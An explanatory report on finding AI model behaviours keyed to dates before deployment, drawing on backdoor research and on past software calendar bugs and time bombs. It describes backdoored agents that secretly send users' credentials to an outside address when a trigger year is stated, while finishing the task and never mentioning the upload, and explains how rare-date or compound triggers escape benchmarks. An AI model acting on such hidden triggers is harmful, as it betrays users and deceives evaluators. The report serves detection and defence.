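# Detecting AI behaviours keyed to dates or rare calendar conditions before deployment

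## What a date-keyed behaviour is and how a model learns the date

A date-keyed behaviour is something an AI model does only when its input indicates a certain date, period or recurring calendar condition. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Developers and outside evaluators usually test a model over a few weeks before its release, and people then use it for months or years, so most of the dates of its use fall after testing ends. A model with a behaviour keyed to one of those later dates can pass every test whose prompt gives the current date.

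Conventional software has had this problem for decades. Programmers make mistakes in calendar arithmetic that go unnoticed until a particular day, and a few have deliberately written time bombs, code that acts at or after a set time. In both cases the condition is written in the program, where a person can read it. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers, called weights, and no one can read a date condition directly from them.

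### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training sets the network's numerical weights. Developers train the model first on a very large body of text, then on smaller collections of examples and the model's own graded attempts, which turn it into an assistant. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Some developers publish their weights, and other people fine-tune these open-weight models and share the results online.

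A chat service puts a system prompt before the user's message to give the model instructions and context, often including today's date. A chat template, which is code shipped with the model, then turns all the messages into the exact text the model reads, and many templates insert the date themselves.

An agent is a model that can act through surrounding software, called the harness, which supplies its context and tools. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text such as a command to run or an email to send, and the harness executes it and returns the result as text. The damage a hidden behaviour can do therefore depends largely on the harness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a model on an isolated machine cannot send data anywhere, whatever its weights encode, while a model with credentials and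 network access can act on the user's behalf.

Much of pre-deployment evaluation consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers also run agents in simulated workplaces and try to provoke harmful answers. Nearly all of this testing consists of sending the model inputs and scoring its outputs, so the date in those inputs matters.

### Where the date comes from

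A model has no clock, and its weights are the same on Friday as on Monday. It can respond to the date only if text in its input states or suggests one. That text can come from a template, a provider's server, or a harness and its tools.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, studied the chat templates of six open models from five vendors. All six templates write a date into the opening text, and five take it from the clock of the computer that formats the request. With those five, the same conversation formatted on different days gives the model different inputs. The sixth, for Meta's Llama 3.1, writes 26 July 2024 unless the calling software passes another date.

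Few testers control the date in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards, and none fixed the date by default. On one public leaderboard, the saved prompts for another Llama model gave the date as 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September. An evaluator who keeps the default settings tests the model with either the date of the run or an outdated default date, and may have no record of which.

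Reading a model's published template is also not enough to tell whether the model receives the date, because a provider can add the date on its own server. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-5.1 an empty system prompt and asked for the date, and it answered correctly. They then tried Qwen3, whose default template contains no date, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Qwen3 had no tools or internet access but still gave the current date, 10 July 2026.

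Agents can also look up the date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a clock tool and a simulated calendar in which a user books an appointment, leaves, and returns to the same conversation later. When the prompt contained no date, the agents reliably called the clock. Many then noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed but still told the user to prepare for it, so having a date in the input does not guarantee that the answer will depend on it.

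A model with no date in its input relies on an assumption about the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this assumption by asking models for the current year and by giving them openings such as "In 1960 there" to find the year at which the preferred verb changed from "was" to "is" or "will". For models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt, the models' direct answers matched it 94.6% of the time across 351 target years, but the year implied by their verbs matched it 1.7% of the time.

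Because of that result, we need two terms. The stated date is the current date written in the model's input. The implied date is the present as the model infers it from language and events, regardless of the stated date. A hidden condition could depend on either one, and a tester who edits the system prompt has good evidence only that the stated date has changed.

### Triggers and payloads

The trigger is the condition in the input that switches on a hidden behaviour, and the payload is that behaviour. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that someone has deliberately trained into a model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, defines a backdoor in the usual way, as a rule that produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

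Matsuoka writes the trigger as a yes-or-no function of everything that reaches the model, T(x, e, m, h). Here x is the current conversation, e is the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), m is stored memory or configuration, and h is the state of the harness. The system follows the malicious policy when T equals 1 and the benign one when T equals 0.

The notation is useful because a date can enter through any of the four arguments. A user may mention it, a retrieved email may carry a timestamp, a memory file may record when the agent last ran, and the harness may write the date into the system prompt. A tester who changes the date only in the system prompt leaves old dates in the other three arguments. Matsuoka draws the related conclusion that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it behaves inside a different harness.

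Trained networks only approximate this yes-or-no function. A real trigger may fire on most matching inputs and occasionally on others, or respond weakly to inputs that only resemble a match. So although the yes-or-no definition describes what a tester is looking for, the measurements are rates.

### Kinds of calendar condition

A threshold condition, such as "the stated date is 1 January 2027 or later", becomes true at a date and stays true afterwards. A tester can satisfy it with one date far enough ahead, without knowing exactly where the threshold lies.

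The other calendar conditions are harder to trigger in a test. A closed period, such as the last two weeks before the US presidential election of November 2028, has an end as well as a beginning, so test dates after it miss the behaviour just as dates before it do. A single day, such as 15 March 2027, leaves only one date that works. Some recurring days are rare, so an evaluator who tested a model on every day of 2026 and 2027 would still miss a behaviour keyed to 29 February.

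A trigger can also require both a date and another fact, such as a place or a task. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a test model with a two-part trigger, though neither part is a date. The model shows a political slant only when a prompt both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a policy position. If one of the conditions were a date, the number of combinations to search would multiply. For example, 365 days, 40 types of task and 10 countries make 146,000 combinations, before any variation in wording.

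### Three origins

A model's original developer can plant a condition in it, and so can people who modify it later. Matsuoka's list of possible culprits includes those who fine-tune a published model, merge it with another, or compress it to run on smaller machines. The same conditional behaviour can also come from an instruction in an agent's memory or in a plug-in, even when nothing is wrong with the weights. There is little evidence that anyone has done real damage this way. Matsuoka reviewed public sources up to 5 August 2026 and found demonstrations of the separate components, but no documented case that ran from a dormant implant through to widespread destruction.

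An outsider with no control over training can try to get poisoned examples into the data a developer collects. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data that did little by itself could produce a hidden backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples. Checking each dataset separately may therefore miss the danger.

A model can also learn a condition by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it general questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip. The training data contained no conversations about fishing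 trips. The model had linked a broad change in behaviour to a surface feature that the harmful examples shared.

Released models show milder forms of this behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace them to the way developers assemble training data from separate batches. Each batch has incidental patterns of phrasing or format that a model can wrongly learn to treat as a signal for how to respond. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the right answer. The team also built a search tool, which found various misplaced behaviours in models of the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 generations.

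Neither study tested a date as the accidental trigger, so the evidence for this danger is indirect, but the danger is plausible. If a template stamps the current date on training examples, a batch prepared in one week carries that week's date, which becomes another incidental feature of the batch. Zahran and colleagues came close to testing this when they fine-tuned five models on identical examples and varied only the inserted date. In one model, a date chosen for its disruptive effect sharply changed the direction of the first training update. They detected no difference in how the models later behaved, but this is only weakly reassuring because they used just 64 training examples.

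Conditional behaviour of this sort, planted or accidental, can survive ordinary safety training, as both Haselhorst and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues report.

### Why ordinary evaluation misses it

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of a behaviour keyed to a date in *SilentCall*. They built agents with a hidden payload and checked which tests could detect it. The agents handle software-engineering requests by issuing commands to a computer. They do what the user asks when the system prompt states a year before 2026, but when it states 2026, they issue the requested command along with a second one that sends the user's credentials to an outside address.

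The team made three versions at each of two model sizes, plus a harmless fine-tune of each size for comparison. They ran 1,000 requests in each of two conditions, which differed only in the stated year.

| Agent | Misbehaved, earlier year stated | Misbehaved, 2026 stated | Average score on 18 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, harmless | 0% | 0% | 44.9 |
| Smaller model, hidden payload (3 versions) | 0–0.3% | 99.6–99.7% | 45.5–46.2 |
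| Larger model, harmless | 0% | 0% | 56.0 |
| Larger model, hidden payload (3 versions) | 0.3–0.6% | 99.7–99.9% | 55.4–56.1 |

The two middle columns show an almost perfect switch in behaviour. The benchmark scores in the last column don't reveal it, although the 18 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. At the smaller size, the compromised agents score slightly higher than the harmless one. At the larger size, some score higher and others lower.

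Individual benchmarks did show gaps between the compromised and harmless agents, but an evaluator could not have used them. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one compromised version of the larger model scored 84.6, against 92.3 for the harmless agent. The team had trained only one harmless agent of that size, so it could not tell whether the gap was ordinary variation between training runs. On XSTest, another safety benchmark, the compromised agents did better than the harmless ones. An outside evaluator would find such scores even harder to interpret, having no harmless version of the model for comparison.

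Pallakonda and colleagues explain that benchmarks can miss a payload because they measure average behaviour, and the payload changes behaviour only under its trigger. If a share q of the test items satisfies the trigger, and the model misbehaves at rate r₁ on those items and r₀ on the rest, the overall rate is q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀. A benchmark run normally has a single date, or none, so for a purely calendar trigger q is either 0 or 1 for the whole run, and before the trigger date it is 0. Adding questions under the same date does not help, because they all test the same point on the calendar. Spreading 1,000 questions evenly over a year would help little, because a trigger confined to one day would affect only about three of them, too few to change the score noticeably.

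Besides setting the right year, an evaluator also has to log and inspect the agent's commands, because the replies may not reveal the payload. In 95–97% of the cases where the payload fired, the agent also issued the command the user wanted, so the work still got done. In the main test, no reply from any of the six compromised agents mentioned the upload. The model before fine-tuning mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies when the researchers placed the same command and its result in the conversation. The researchers also detected the compromised agents by sampling at high randomness, comparing weights and checking each command before it ran.

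These results show that such an agent can pass standard benchmarks, but they come from one model family, one payload and one trigger year, and they don't indicate how many such agents exist. They also don't show whether the agents learned to act from 2026 onwards, as Pallakonda and colleagues describe, or only during 2026, because every triggered request stated 2026 and every other request stated an earlier year. An evaluator who tested only 2027 would catch the first behaviour but could miss the second.

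## How accidental calendar defects in software were found

When a conventional program has failed on a particular date, engineers have often published what went wrong and how they learned of it. These accounts help anyone testing a model, because some ways of finding a calendar defect also work on a trained network and others don't. In several well-known cases, people learned of the defect only when the date came and the software failed, but in others they caught it in advance by reading code or testing.

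### Why the defects gather at certain dates

Most of these failures occur on boundary dates, when calendar rules or number formats change. A calculation that works on one ordinary day will usually work on the next thousand, so a mistake shows only when a rule the programmer forgot applies.

The leap-year rule is a common example. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400 (Microsoft, 2016). So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. In the same guide for programmers, Microsoft describes two coding mistakes as the most dangerous. One is to add 1 to the year without changing the month or day, which turns 29 February 2016 into 29 February 2017, a date that does not exist. The other is to reserve exactly 365 places in memory for the days of a year, which leaves no place for 31 December in a leap year, the 366th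 day.

Number formats can make software fail on dates that look unremarkable. Route Fifty's *Do not pass Go, do not collect 2000 without the dating game* (1999) warned about 10 October 2000, when some programs would have to fit an eight-digit date, 10/10/2000, into their date fields for the first time. A more important limit is that many computers store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, with one reserved for the sign, so the largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Software that uses this format to count the seconds since the start of 1970 will exceed that limit on 19 January 2038.

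Knowing the dates did not prevent the failures. Route Fifty's list, published in January 1999, also included 29 February 2000 and 31 December 2000 because some programs would not expect a 366th day. In later leap years, a music player failed on 31 December and a cloud service failed on 29 February.

### Failures on the day

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs customers' applications on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers. In an analysis signed by Bill Laing, Microsoft traced Azure's outage of 29 February 2012 to a single faulty date calculation.

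1. When a virtual machine started, a program inside it called the guest agent created a security certificate. The certificate was valid for one year, and the machine needed it to receive encrypted data from the server.
2. The guest agent worked out the expiry date by adding 1 to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, so the certificate could not be created and the guest agent shut down.
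3. A second program on the server, the host agent, waited 25 minutes for the guest agent to make contact. It then restarted the virtual machine, and the same thing happened again.
4. After three failures the host agent reported the server's hardware as faulty. Its designers had assumed that a guest agent with a software problem would report an error.
5. The software in charge of the cluster, a group of about 1,000 servers, took the server out of use and restarted its virtual machines on healthy servers. The guest agents failed there too, and the system began to mark those servers as faulty.
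6. When enough servers in a cluster had gone this way, a safety limit stopped automatic repairs and left the cluster to human operators.

The first certificates failed at midnight Universal Time, which was 4 p.m. on 28 February in the US Pacific time zone. Some clusters were in the middle of a software update that was starting many virtual machines, and they reached the safety limit 75 minutes later. Developers identified the bug at 6:38 p.m., and at 6:55 p.m. Microsoft stopped customers everywhere from changing their applications, which it had never done before. The repair then caused a second outage. Engineers had tested a corrected package on one server without checking that its virtual machines could reach the network. When they sent it to seven clusters at once, every virtual machine there lost its connection.

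The defect appeared only when a virtual machine started on 29 February, and machines that were already running continued normally. A tester who moved the clock forward on a running system without starting a new virtual machine would have missed it. People who test AI agents can make the same mistake as the host agent, attributing a date-dependent failure to faulty equipment and discarding the run.

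The Zune, Microsoft's portable music player, stopped working on 31 December 2008. The 30 GB model checked the date as it started up, according to Microsoft's *hello w0rld0*, a blog by one of the company's employees, and on that day the check never finished. CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, works through the faulty code. The device stored the date as a number of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1, and a loop converted that number into a year:

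- The loop continued as long as more than 365 days remained.
- In an ordinary year, it subtracted 365 days and moved on to the next year.
- In a leap year, it subtracted 366 days and moved on, but only if more than 366 days remained.

By this count 31 December 2008 was day 10,593 (the CITP post gives 10,592, which is off by one). The years 1980 to 2007 contain 10,227 days, so the loop reached 2008 with 366 days left. The loop continued because 366 is more than 365, but it subtracted nothing because 366 is not more than 366, so it repeated forever with the same numbers. A day later, 367 days would have been left, and the loop would have subtracted 366 and finished correctly on the first day of 2009. In its official statement, reproduced in *Zune in the zone* (2009), Microsoft accordingly told owners that the problem would resolve itself on 1 January.

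The Zune went on sale in late 2006, so this was the first time any of the players had run on the 366th day of a year. Microsoft's 2016 guide describes an earlier failure on the same day of the year. On 31 December 1996, control systems at aluminium smelters in New Zealand and Tasmania shut down at midnight, and the uncontrolled temperature of the molten metal caused millions of dollars of damage.

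On 1 March 2010, older PlayStation 3 consoles could not connect to Sony's online service because their internal clocks had treated 2010 as a leap year and moved from 28 to 29 February. PlayStation.Blog's *PSN Error Update* (2010) also listed games that would not start and clocks that went back to 1 January 2000, and it advised owners not to use the console. PlayStation.Blog's *PlayStation Network Service Restored* (2010) reported that the symptoms went away once the consoles' clocks reached 1 March. Finding this defect through testing required checking the end of February in an ordinary year, because tests on real leap days would have missed it.

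Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software, which many organisations run on their own servers, failed on 1 January 2022. Its malware scanner downloads regular updates, whose version numbers began with the date, so the first update of 2022 was 2201010001. NetSec.News' *Patch Released to Fix Year 2022 Bug in Microsoft Exchange* explains that Exchange tried to store this number in the 32-bit format described above, which has a limit of 2,147,483,647. The scanner crashed and email piled up undelivered. The failure did not pass by itself, because every later date would have given a larger number. This makes it a threshold condition, and a test with any version number from 2022 or later would have exposed the defect.

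Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) describes the fix, which was to number the new updates from 2112330001, as though they dated from 33 December 2021. Administrators had to apply it to each affected server. Servers that did not download the updates never had the problem, because the date that triggered it was in a downloaded file. Setting a server's clock to 2022 in advance would therefore probably not have revealed it.

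People noticed all these failures within hours, but calendar mistakes can also go unnoticed. In an example from Microsoft's guide, a sales report covers "the last year" by going back 365 days. If the period includes a leap day, the report leaves out a day's sales and still looks normal. Hidden payloads in models can be just as hard to notice, as with the agents in the previous section that sent away credentials while completing the user's task. Waiting for the date is therefore a poor way to find such a payload, even for someone prepared to accept the harm.

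### Reading code and taking inventory

Organisations facing the Year 2000 problem knew the date that would trigger it, but had to search their software for the defects. Many programs stored a year as two digits, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a General Accounting Office guide for US federal agencies, warned that the tax authority might be unable to process returns and that payments to disabled veterans could be disrupted. Agencies had to make an inventory of their systems, find the code that handled dates, convert it and test the result. The guide quotes Kevin Schick of the consultancy Gartner Group, who attributed the difficulty to the size of the project rather than to the solution.

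This work found defects before they did harm, but regulators did not trust code reading and repair alone. The FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, called testing the most critical phase, because without it mistakes in the repairs could go unnoticed. GAO reported that testing was taking 50 to 70 percent of a project's time and resources, and NCUA (1998), the regulator of US credit unions, cited an estimate of 50 to 60 percent. HP's *Testing Your Code for Year 2000 Readiness* also warns that testing is no substitute for investigating the code. Someone reading a program can find a date condition that nobody had thought to test, but may also misunderstand behaviour that a test would reveal.

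Automated tools can help review code for calendar defects. After the Azure outage, Microsoft reviewed its existing code and began to extend its analysis tools to catch similar mistakes. Yet its 2016 guide says that the writer knew of no tool that could reliably detect leap-year bugs, and that searching a program's text was of limited help. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) applies static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to date calculations in legal rules. Pedro Vasconcelos, a reader of the CITP post, pointed out that static analysis would also have revealed a path through the Zune's loop that changes neither the year nor the number of days.

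Tiwari, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best systematic evidence in *It's About Time*, a study of 151 date and time bugs and their fixes in open-source Python programs. Most of the bugs involved building a date or time value incorrectly, as the Azure guest agent did. Programmers had often misunderstood how a library behaved, particularly in unusual cases. Most bugs lay within a single function and could be fixed by changing a few lines. The team concluded that static analysis could find common kinds of serious bug.

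Those methods do not work on a trained model's weights, but an evaluator should use them to search the chat template, the harness and the tools for date conditions. Programmers preparing for the Year 2000 knew the date but had to find the affected code, whereas an evaluator examining the weights knows where any hidden condition must be but doesn't know its date.

### Moving the clock forward

Testers can set a computer's clock ahead to see how software behaves on a future date. HP's guidance for the OpenVMS operating system recommends this for testing scenarios after 2000, including whether the system identifies 1 January 2000 as a Saturday. In April 1998 the FFIEC told banks to test the change from 31 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, the first Monday of the year, as well as 29 February 2000 and the change to 1 March.

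Changing the clock on a working computer can itself cause damage. Digital, the original maker of OpenVMS, warned that any large change of time affects many programs, whatever the year, and told customers never to try it on a system in production use. Microsoft's *Windows Operating System Interactions with BIOS and Real Time Clock* advised testers to disconnect the machine from the network and switch off time synchronisation first. For IBM's business computers, Holt's *Don't Touch That System Date* recommended disabling job schedulers and links to other systems, restoring all the data afterwards, and then testing the applications again under the real date. If the clock is set to the wrong year, a scheduler may, for example, run a job that deletes old records.

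Setting a computer's clock to a false date can also spoil the test. Licences and passwords expire, which is one reason ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) preferred date-simulation tools, which give a program a false date without changing the computer's clock. Kerberos, a widely used network login system, by default rejects a machine whose clock is more than five minutes out, according to Microsoft's 2016 guide. A false date can make security certificates fail too. Some of the resulting errors are unrelated to calendar defects, and others stop the program before it reaches the code that contains one.

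In *YEAR 2K TESTING*, a contributor to a mailing list for users of IBM's AS/400 computers pointed out that even when changing the system date works perfectly, the data keeps its old dates. In an accounting system set to a future date, every unpaid bill may look more than 120 days overdue. The program then handles a situation that will never exist, and the test may not cover what will really happen on that date. Companies sold tools to "age" the data to match the new date.

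For new software, Microsoft's guide recommends mocking the clock. Every part of the program gets the time from a single replaceable component instead of reading the computer's clock directly. During a test, the programmer substitutes a component that always returns a chosen date, while login systems and other programs still receive the true time. The method is now routine, and libraries supply the false clock. One Python library, time-machine, released version 3.3.0 in July 2026, announced in *Python: time-machine 3.3.0 lets your tests time-travel even faster* (2026).

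A test of one component can miss a defect that depends on how several components work together. The GAO's testing guide of November 1998, which The IT Law Wiki summarises, therefore set out four levels of testing, from single units of software to end-to-end tests.

Of these methods, moving the clock carries over most directly to a trained model. A tester can change the date in the prompt instead of the computer's clock, and can try hundreds of dates with little effort. The problem of data that does not age to match the new date also carries over. For example, the system prompt may set the year to 2029 while every email in the agent's inbox is from 2026.

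### Two defects caught in testing

GPSD is a free program that reads satellite-navigation receivers, and many servers rely on it for the exact time. GPS satellites originally transmitted the week as a number from 0 to 1,023, which restarts about every 20 years, so the receiving software has to work out which cycle it is in. In October 2019 GPSD's maintainer, Gary Miller, added a check to catch impossible week numbers. *A GPSD time warp* (Edge, 2021) explains that the check subtracted 1,024 weeks if the week number was above 2180 and the count of leap seconds was between 1 and 18. (Leap seconds are occasional one-second corrections that keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation.) A comment in the code described such weeks as "way in the future", but week 2181 began on 24 October 2021. From that day, the program would have reported dates starting in March 2002.

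Miller meant to use the week number for 31 December 2022 but miscalculated it. The correct number, 2242, would only have delayed the failure until January 2023, unless another leap second had come first. *Leap seconds* (2021) attributes the bug to the assumption that leap seconds would be more frequent than they were. Like the Azure defect, this one required two conditions, only one of which was a date.

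The condition was in public source code for 21 months and through three releases before anyone reported it. A reader would have had to convert "2180" into a date to see the danger. The project's own tests were also unlikely to catch it. As Murray (2021) describes in *GPS D (i.e. gpsd) roll over bug..Oct 24th*, the tests fed the program recorded output from real receivers and compared the results with the expected ones. Recordings made before October 2021 could not contain a genuine week 2181. AI benchmarks made from past conversations and documents have the same limitation.

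Stephen Williams found the defect while testing a separate version of GPSD that included some of the newer code, and reported it on 21 July 2021, about three months before the date. Edge does not describe the test, so it is unclear whether Williams deliberately tried future dates. Miller corrected the code within three days, then warned users by email. Zeimetz (2021), in *GPSD time will jump back 1024 weeks at after week=2180 (23-October-2021)*, forwarded the warning to a security mailing list because so many time servers were likely to be affected.

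The other defect, in Boeing's 787 airliner, depended on elapsed time rather than a calendar date. The US Federal Aviation Administration described it in a safety directive published in the Federal Register (2015). Each of the aircraft's four main generators had a control unit with a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a protective shutdown mode. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, they would shut down at the same time, and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight.

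The directive does not give the counter's format, but a counter of hundredths of a second reaches 2,147,483,647 after 248.55 days, so the cause was very probably the same limit that stopped Exchange. Boeing identified the defect in laboratory testing, and the directive mentions no incident in service. Airlines had to switch the power off at least every 120 days until the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required them to install new software instead.

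The counter behind the Boeing defect measured only the time since the power came on, so testing different dates would not have exposed it. An AI agent that runs for months can similarly accumulate state in its memory files or its harness's counters. A tester who starts every trial with a fresh agent will miss the effects of that accumulated state.

### What the record leaves out

| Defect | Condition | How people found it | Before or after harm |
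|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter control systems, 1996 | 366th day of the year | Failure on the day | After |
| Zune, 2008 | 366th day of the year | Failure on the day | After |
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Day after 28 February in an ordinary year | Failure on the day | After |
| Azure, 2012 | 29 February, when a virtual machine starts | Failure on the day | After |
| Exchange, 2022 | Update numbered for 2022 or later | Failure on the day | After |
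| Year 2000 problem | Two-digit year changes from 99 to 00 | Inventory, code reading and clock-forward tests | Before, where the work was done in time |
| GPSD, 2021 | Week above 2180 and fewer than 19 leap seconds | Testing a modified version | About three months before |
| Boeing 787, 2015 | 248 days of continuous power | Laboratory testing | Before any incident the directive mentions |

Five of the eight rows are failures on the day, but this may overstate how often calendar defects escape testing. A company has to explain publicly why its product stopped working for all its customers at once, whereas a programmer who notices a leap-year mistake before release usually just corrects it. Microsoft, for example, said it had reviewed its code after the Azure outage but did not list any defects that the review found. The two defects that testing found early became public because GPSD's developers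 work in the open and aviation regulators publish safety directives.

Quiet errors are also missing from the table, because nobody may ever connect a slightly wrong total with a leap day. Time-zone mistakes were the largest cause of the bugs in the sample that Tiwari and colleagues collected, yet they caused none of the failures in the table, which suggests how much the famous cases differ from everyday ones. The sample is also incomplete because it contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed in public.

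## How deliberate time bombs in software were found

The author of a time bomb can set it for any day and try to hide the code, so lists of boundary dates are little help in finding one. People have still found several time bombs before they were due to go off, mostly by reading the code or analysing it with software.

### Nine packages set for 2027 and 2028

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. NuGet is the main registry for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine malicious packages on NuGet, all published in 2023 and 2024 from an account named shanhai666. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) put their total downloads at 9,488.

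Most of the packages helped programs use databases, and they worked as advertised. The payload took up about 20 lines among thousands of lines of useful code, and it ran in three steps:

1. Each time the application sent a query to its database, the package compared the computer's clock with a date written in the code. One version used 8 August 2027 and another used 29 November 2028.
2. If the date had passed, the package drew a random number between 1 and 100.
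3. If the number was above 80, the package shut down the whole application immediately, without an error message or a log entry.

With a 20% chance of a shutdown at each query, an application would last five queries on average. Pandya calculates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds. The crashes would have been obvious, but their randomness would have hidden the cause. Programmers usually investigate a crash by repeating the action that came just before it, and the same query would have worked four times out of five. The next crash would have come at a different point, again with nothing in the log. Pandya expects companies would have taken the crashes for ordinary bugs or hardware faults, and adds that by 2027 many of the people who installed the packages would have changed jobs.

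The code checks whether the date has passed a threshold, so setting a computer's clock to 2029 would have switched the payload on. A tester would still have had an 80% chance of missing it with one query, but only about a 1% chance with 20. An AI model may also show date-triggered behaviour only some of the time, so testers have the same reason to repeat each test on a chosen date.

Socket's researchers could read the date in the code, so they did not need to change the clock. In one version it appeared as the numbers 2027, 8 and 8. In the other it was a count of milliseconds since the start of 1970, which converts to a date in one step.

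It is less clear how Socket first noticed the packages. Pandya shows an alert from the company's AI scanner for one of them, Sharp7Extend, but does not explain how the team found the other eight. The shared account may have led the researchers to them. Sharp7Extend was easier to catch because it was active from the moment of installation. It was made for programs that control industrial machines, and it was set to shut those programs down at random until 6 June 2028. After 30 to 90 minutes, it also made most commands to the machines fail silently. The alert is therefore weak evidence that a scanner can find a payload that is not yet active.

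### Two insiders whose colleagues found the code

A time bomb is a kind of logic bomb, the security term for code that does harm when some condition is met. Employees have planted several in their own companies' systems.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yung-Hsun Lin*, a systems administrator at Medco Health Solutions feared losing the job and in October 2003 planted code to erase nearly everything on about 70 servers. Medco managed prescription benefits in the United States, and the data included records that pharmacists used to check whether a patient's drugs would interact dangerously. The code was set to run on the administrator's birthday, 23 April 2004, but a mistake in it kept it from doing anything that day. Although the administrator had kept the job, they corrected the mistake in September and reset the code for their next birthday.

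On 1 January 2005 a colleague who was investigating a system error found the code inside other scripts, and Medco's security staff disabled it. The code had been on the servers for 15 months. The administrator pleaded guilty and received 30 months in prison, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced in *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison* (2008).

In the other case, the US mortgage company Fannie Mae fired a contractor on 24 October 2008 but did not cut off the contractor's network access until late that evening. That afternoon the contractor planted a script that would have destroyed the data on almost 5,000 servers on 31 January 2009. A senior engineer found the script on 29 October, five days after it was planted, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland in *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years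 in Prison* (2010).

Network Computing's *Fannie Mae Contractor Indicted For Logic Bomb* quotes an FBI agent as saying that an engineer found the malicious script by accident. It was at the bottom of a legitimate script, below about a page of blank lines. eWeek reported that the legitimate script ran every day at 9 a.m., which may explain why the engineer opened it so soon.

Both colleagues found the time bombs by luck. Each opened a file for another reason, with no date in mind, and could read what the code would do. We cannot estimate from two court cases how often such luck occurs, because a bomb that nobody finds, or that a company quietly removes, never leads to a trial.

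### Temporal Search

A worm, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer, may reach thousands of machines within hours, so defenders can't rely on luck. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) presents a method for working out a worm's timetable by running it on a virtual machine and manipulating the clock.

Speeding up the clock is not enough to find every time bomb. The Kama Sutra worm deletes files on the 3rd of every month, but it checks the date only once, 30 minutes after infecting a computer or after a restart. If an analyst infects a machine on 1 January and then runs through a whole year in an hour, the worm checks the date only on 1 January and does nothing for the rest of the year. Crandall and colleagues add that malware can easily detect a large change in the clock's speed, and that analysts do not learn why a behaviour occurred by speeding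 up the clock.

Their method looks for the comparison that the worm makes with the date:

1. **Find possible timers.** The virtual machine runs for four periods of about eight seconds. Its clock runs at a different speed in each, from about 0.7 to 1.4 times the true speed in the Linux test. Software counts how often each memory location changes and keeps the 100 locations whose rate of change best follows the speed of the clock.
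2. **Check that they count.** A timer changes by the same amount every time, such as 1 or 10,000. The software uses symbolic execution, which follows a value through a program as a formula instead of a number, to discard locations that do not change this way.
3. **Find slower timers.** Linux adds 1 to its count of seconds only when its count of microseconds reaches a million. Reversing the result of that comparison makes the seconds go up 100 times a second, so the first step can now pick them out.
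4. **Follow the time into the worm.** The software labels the timer's value and records every comparison the processor makes with a number calculated from it.
5. **Reverse the worm's comparison.** The worm then behaves as though its date had come.
6. **Work back to the calendar.** The analyst starts from the comparison and reverses the date arithmetic to find which clock values satisfy it.

The 2001 worm Code Red illustrates the last three steps. The software recorded comparisons with the numbers 20 and 28. Working back from these comparisons gave a period from 20 to 28 February 2006, when the worm would attack the White House's internet address. The analyst never has to guess a date, because the method produces it.

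Crandall and colleagues found the main timers in both Linux and Windows, then tried the method on six Windows worms.

| Worm | When it acts | What the software found |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Spreads until the 20th of the month, then attacks until the 28th | Both days |
| Blaster.E | Attacks from September to December, and from the 16th in other months | The day but not the months |
| Klez.A | Wipes files on the 13th of every other month | The day but not the months |
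| MyParty.A | Spreads from 25 to 29 January 2002 | The days but not the month or a usable year |
| Kama Sutra | Deletes files on the 3rd of every month | Nothing useful |
| Sober.X | Acts 23, 68 and 69 days after 29 October 2005 | Nothing useful |

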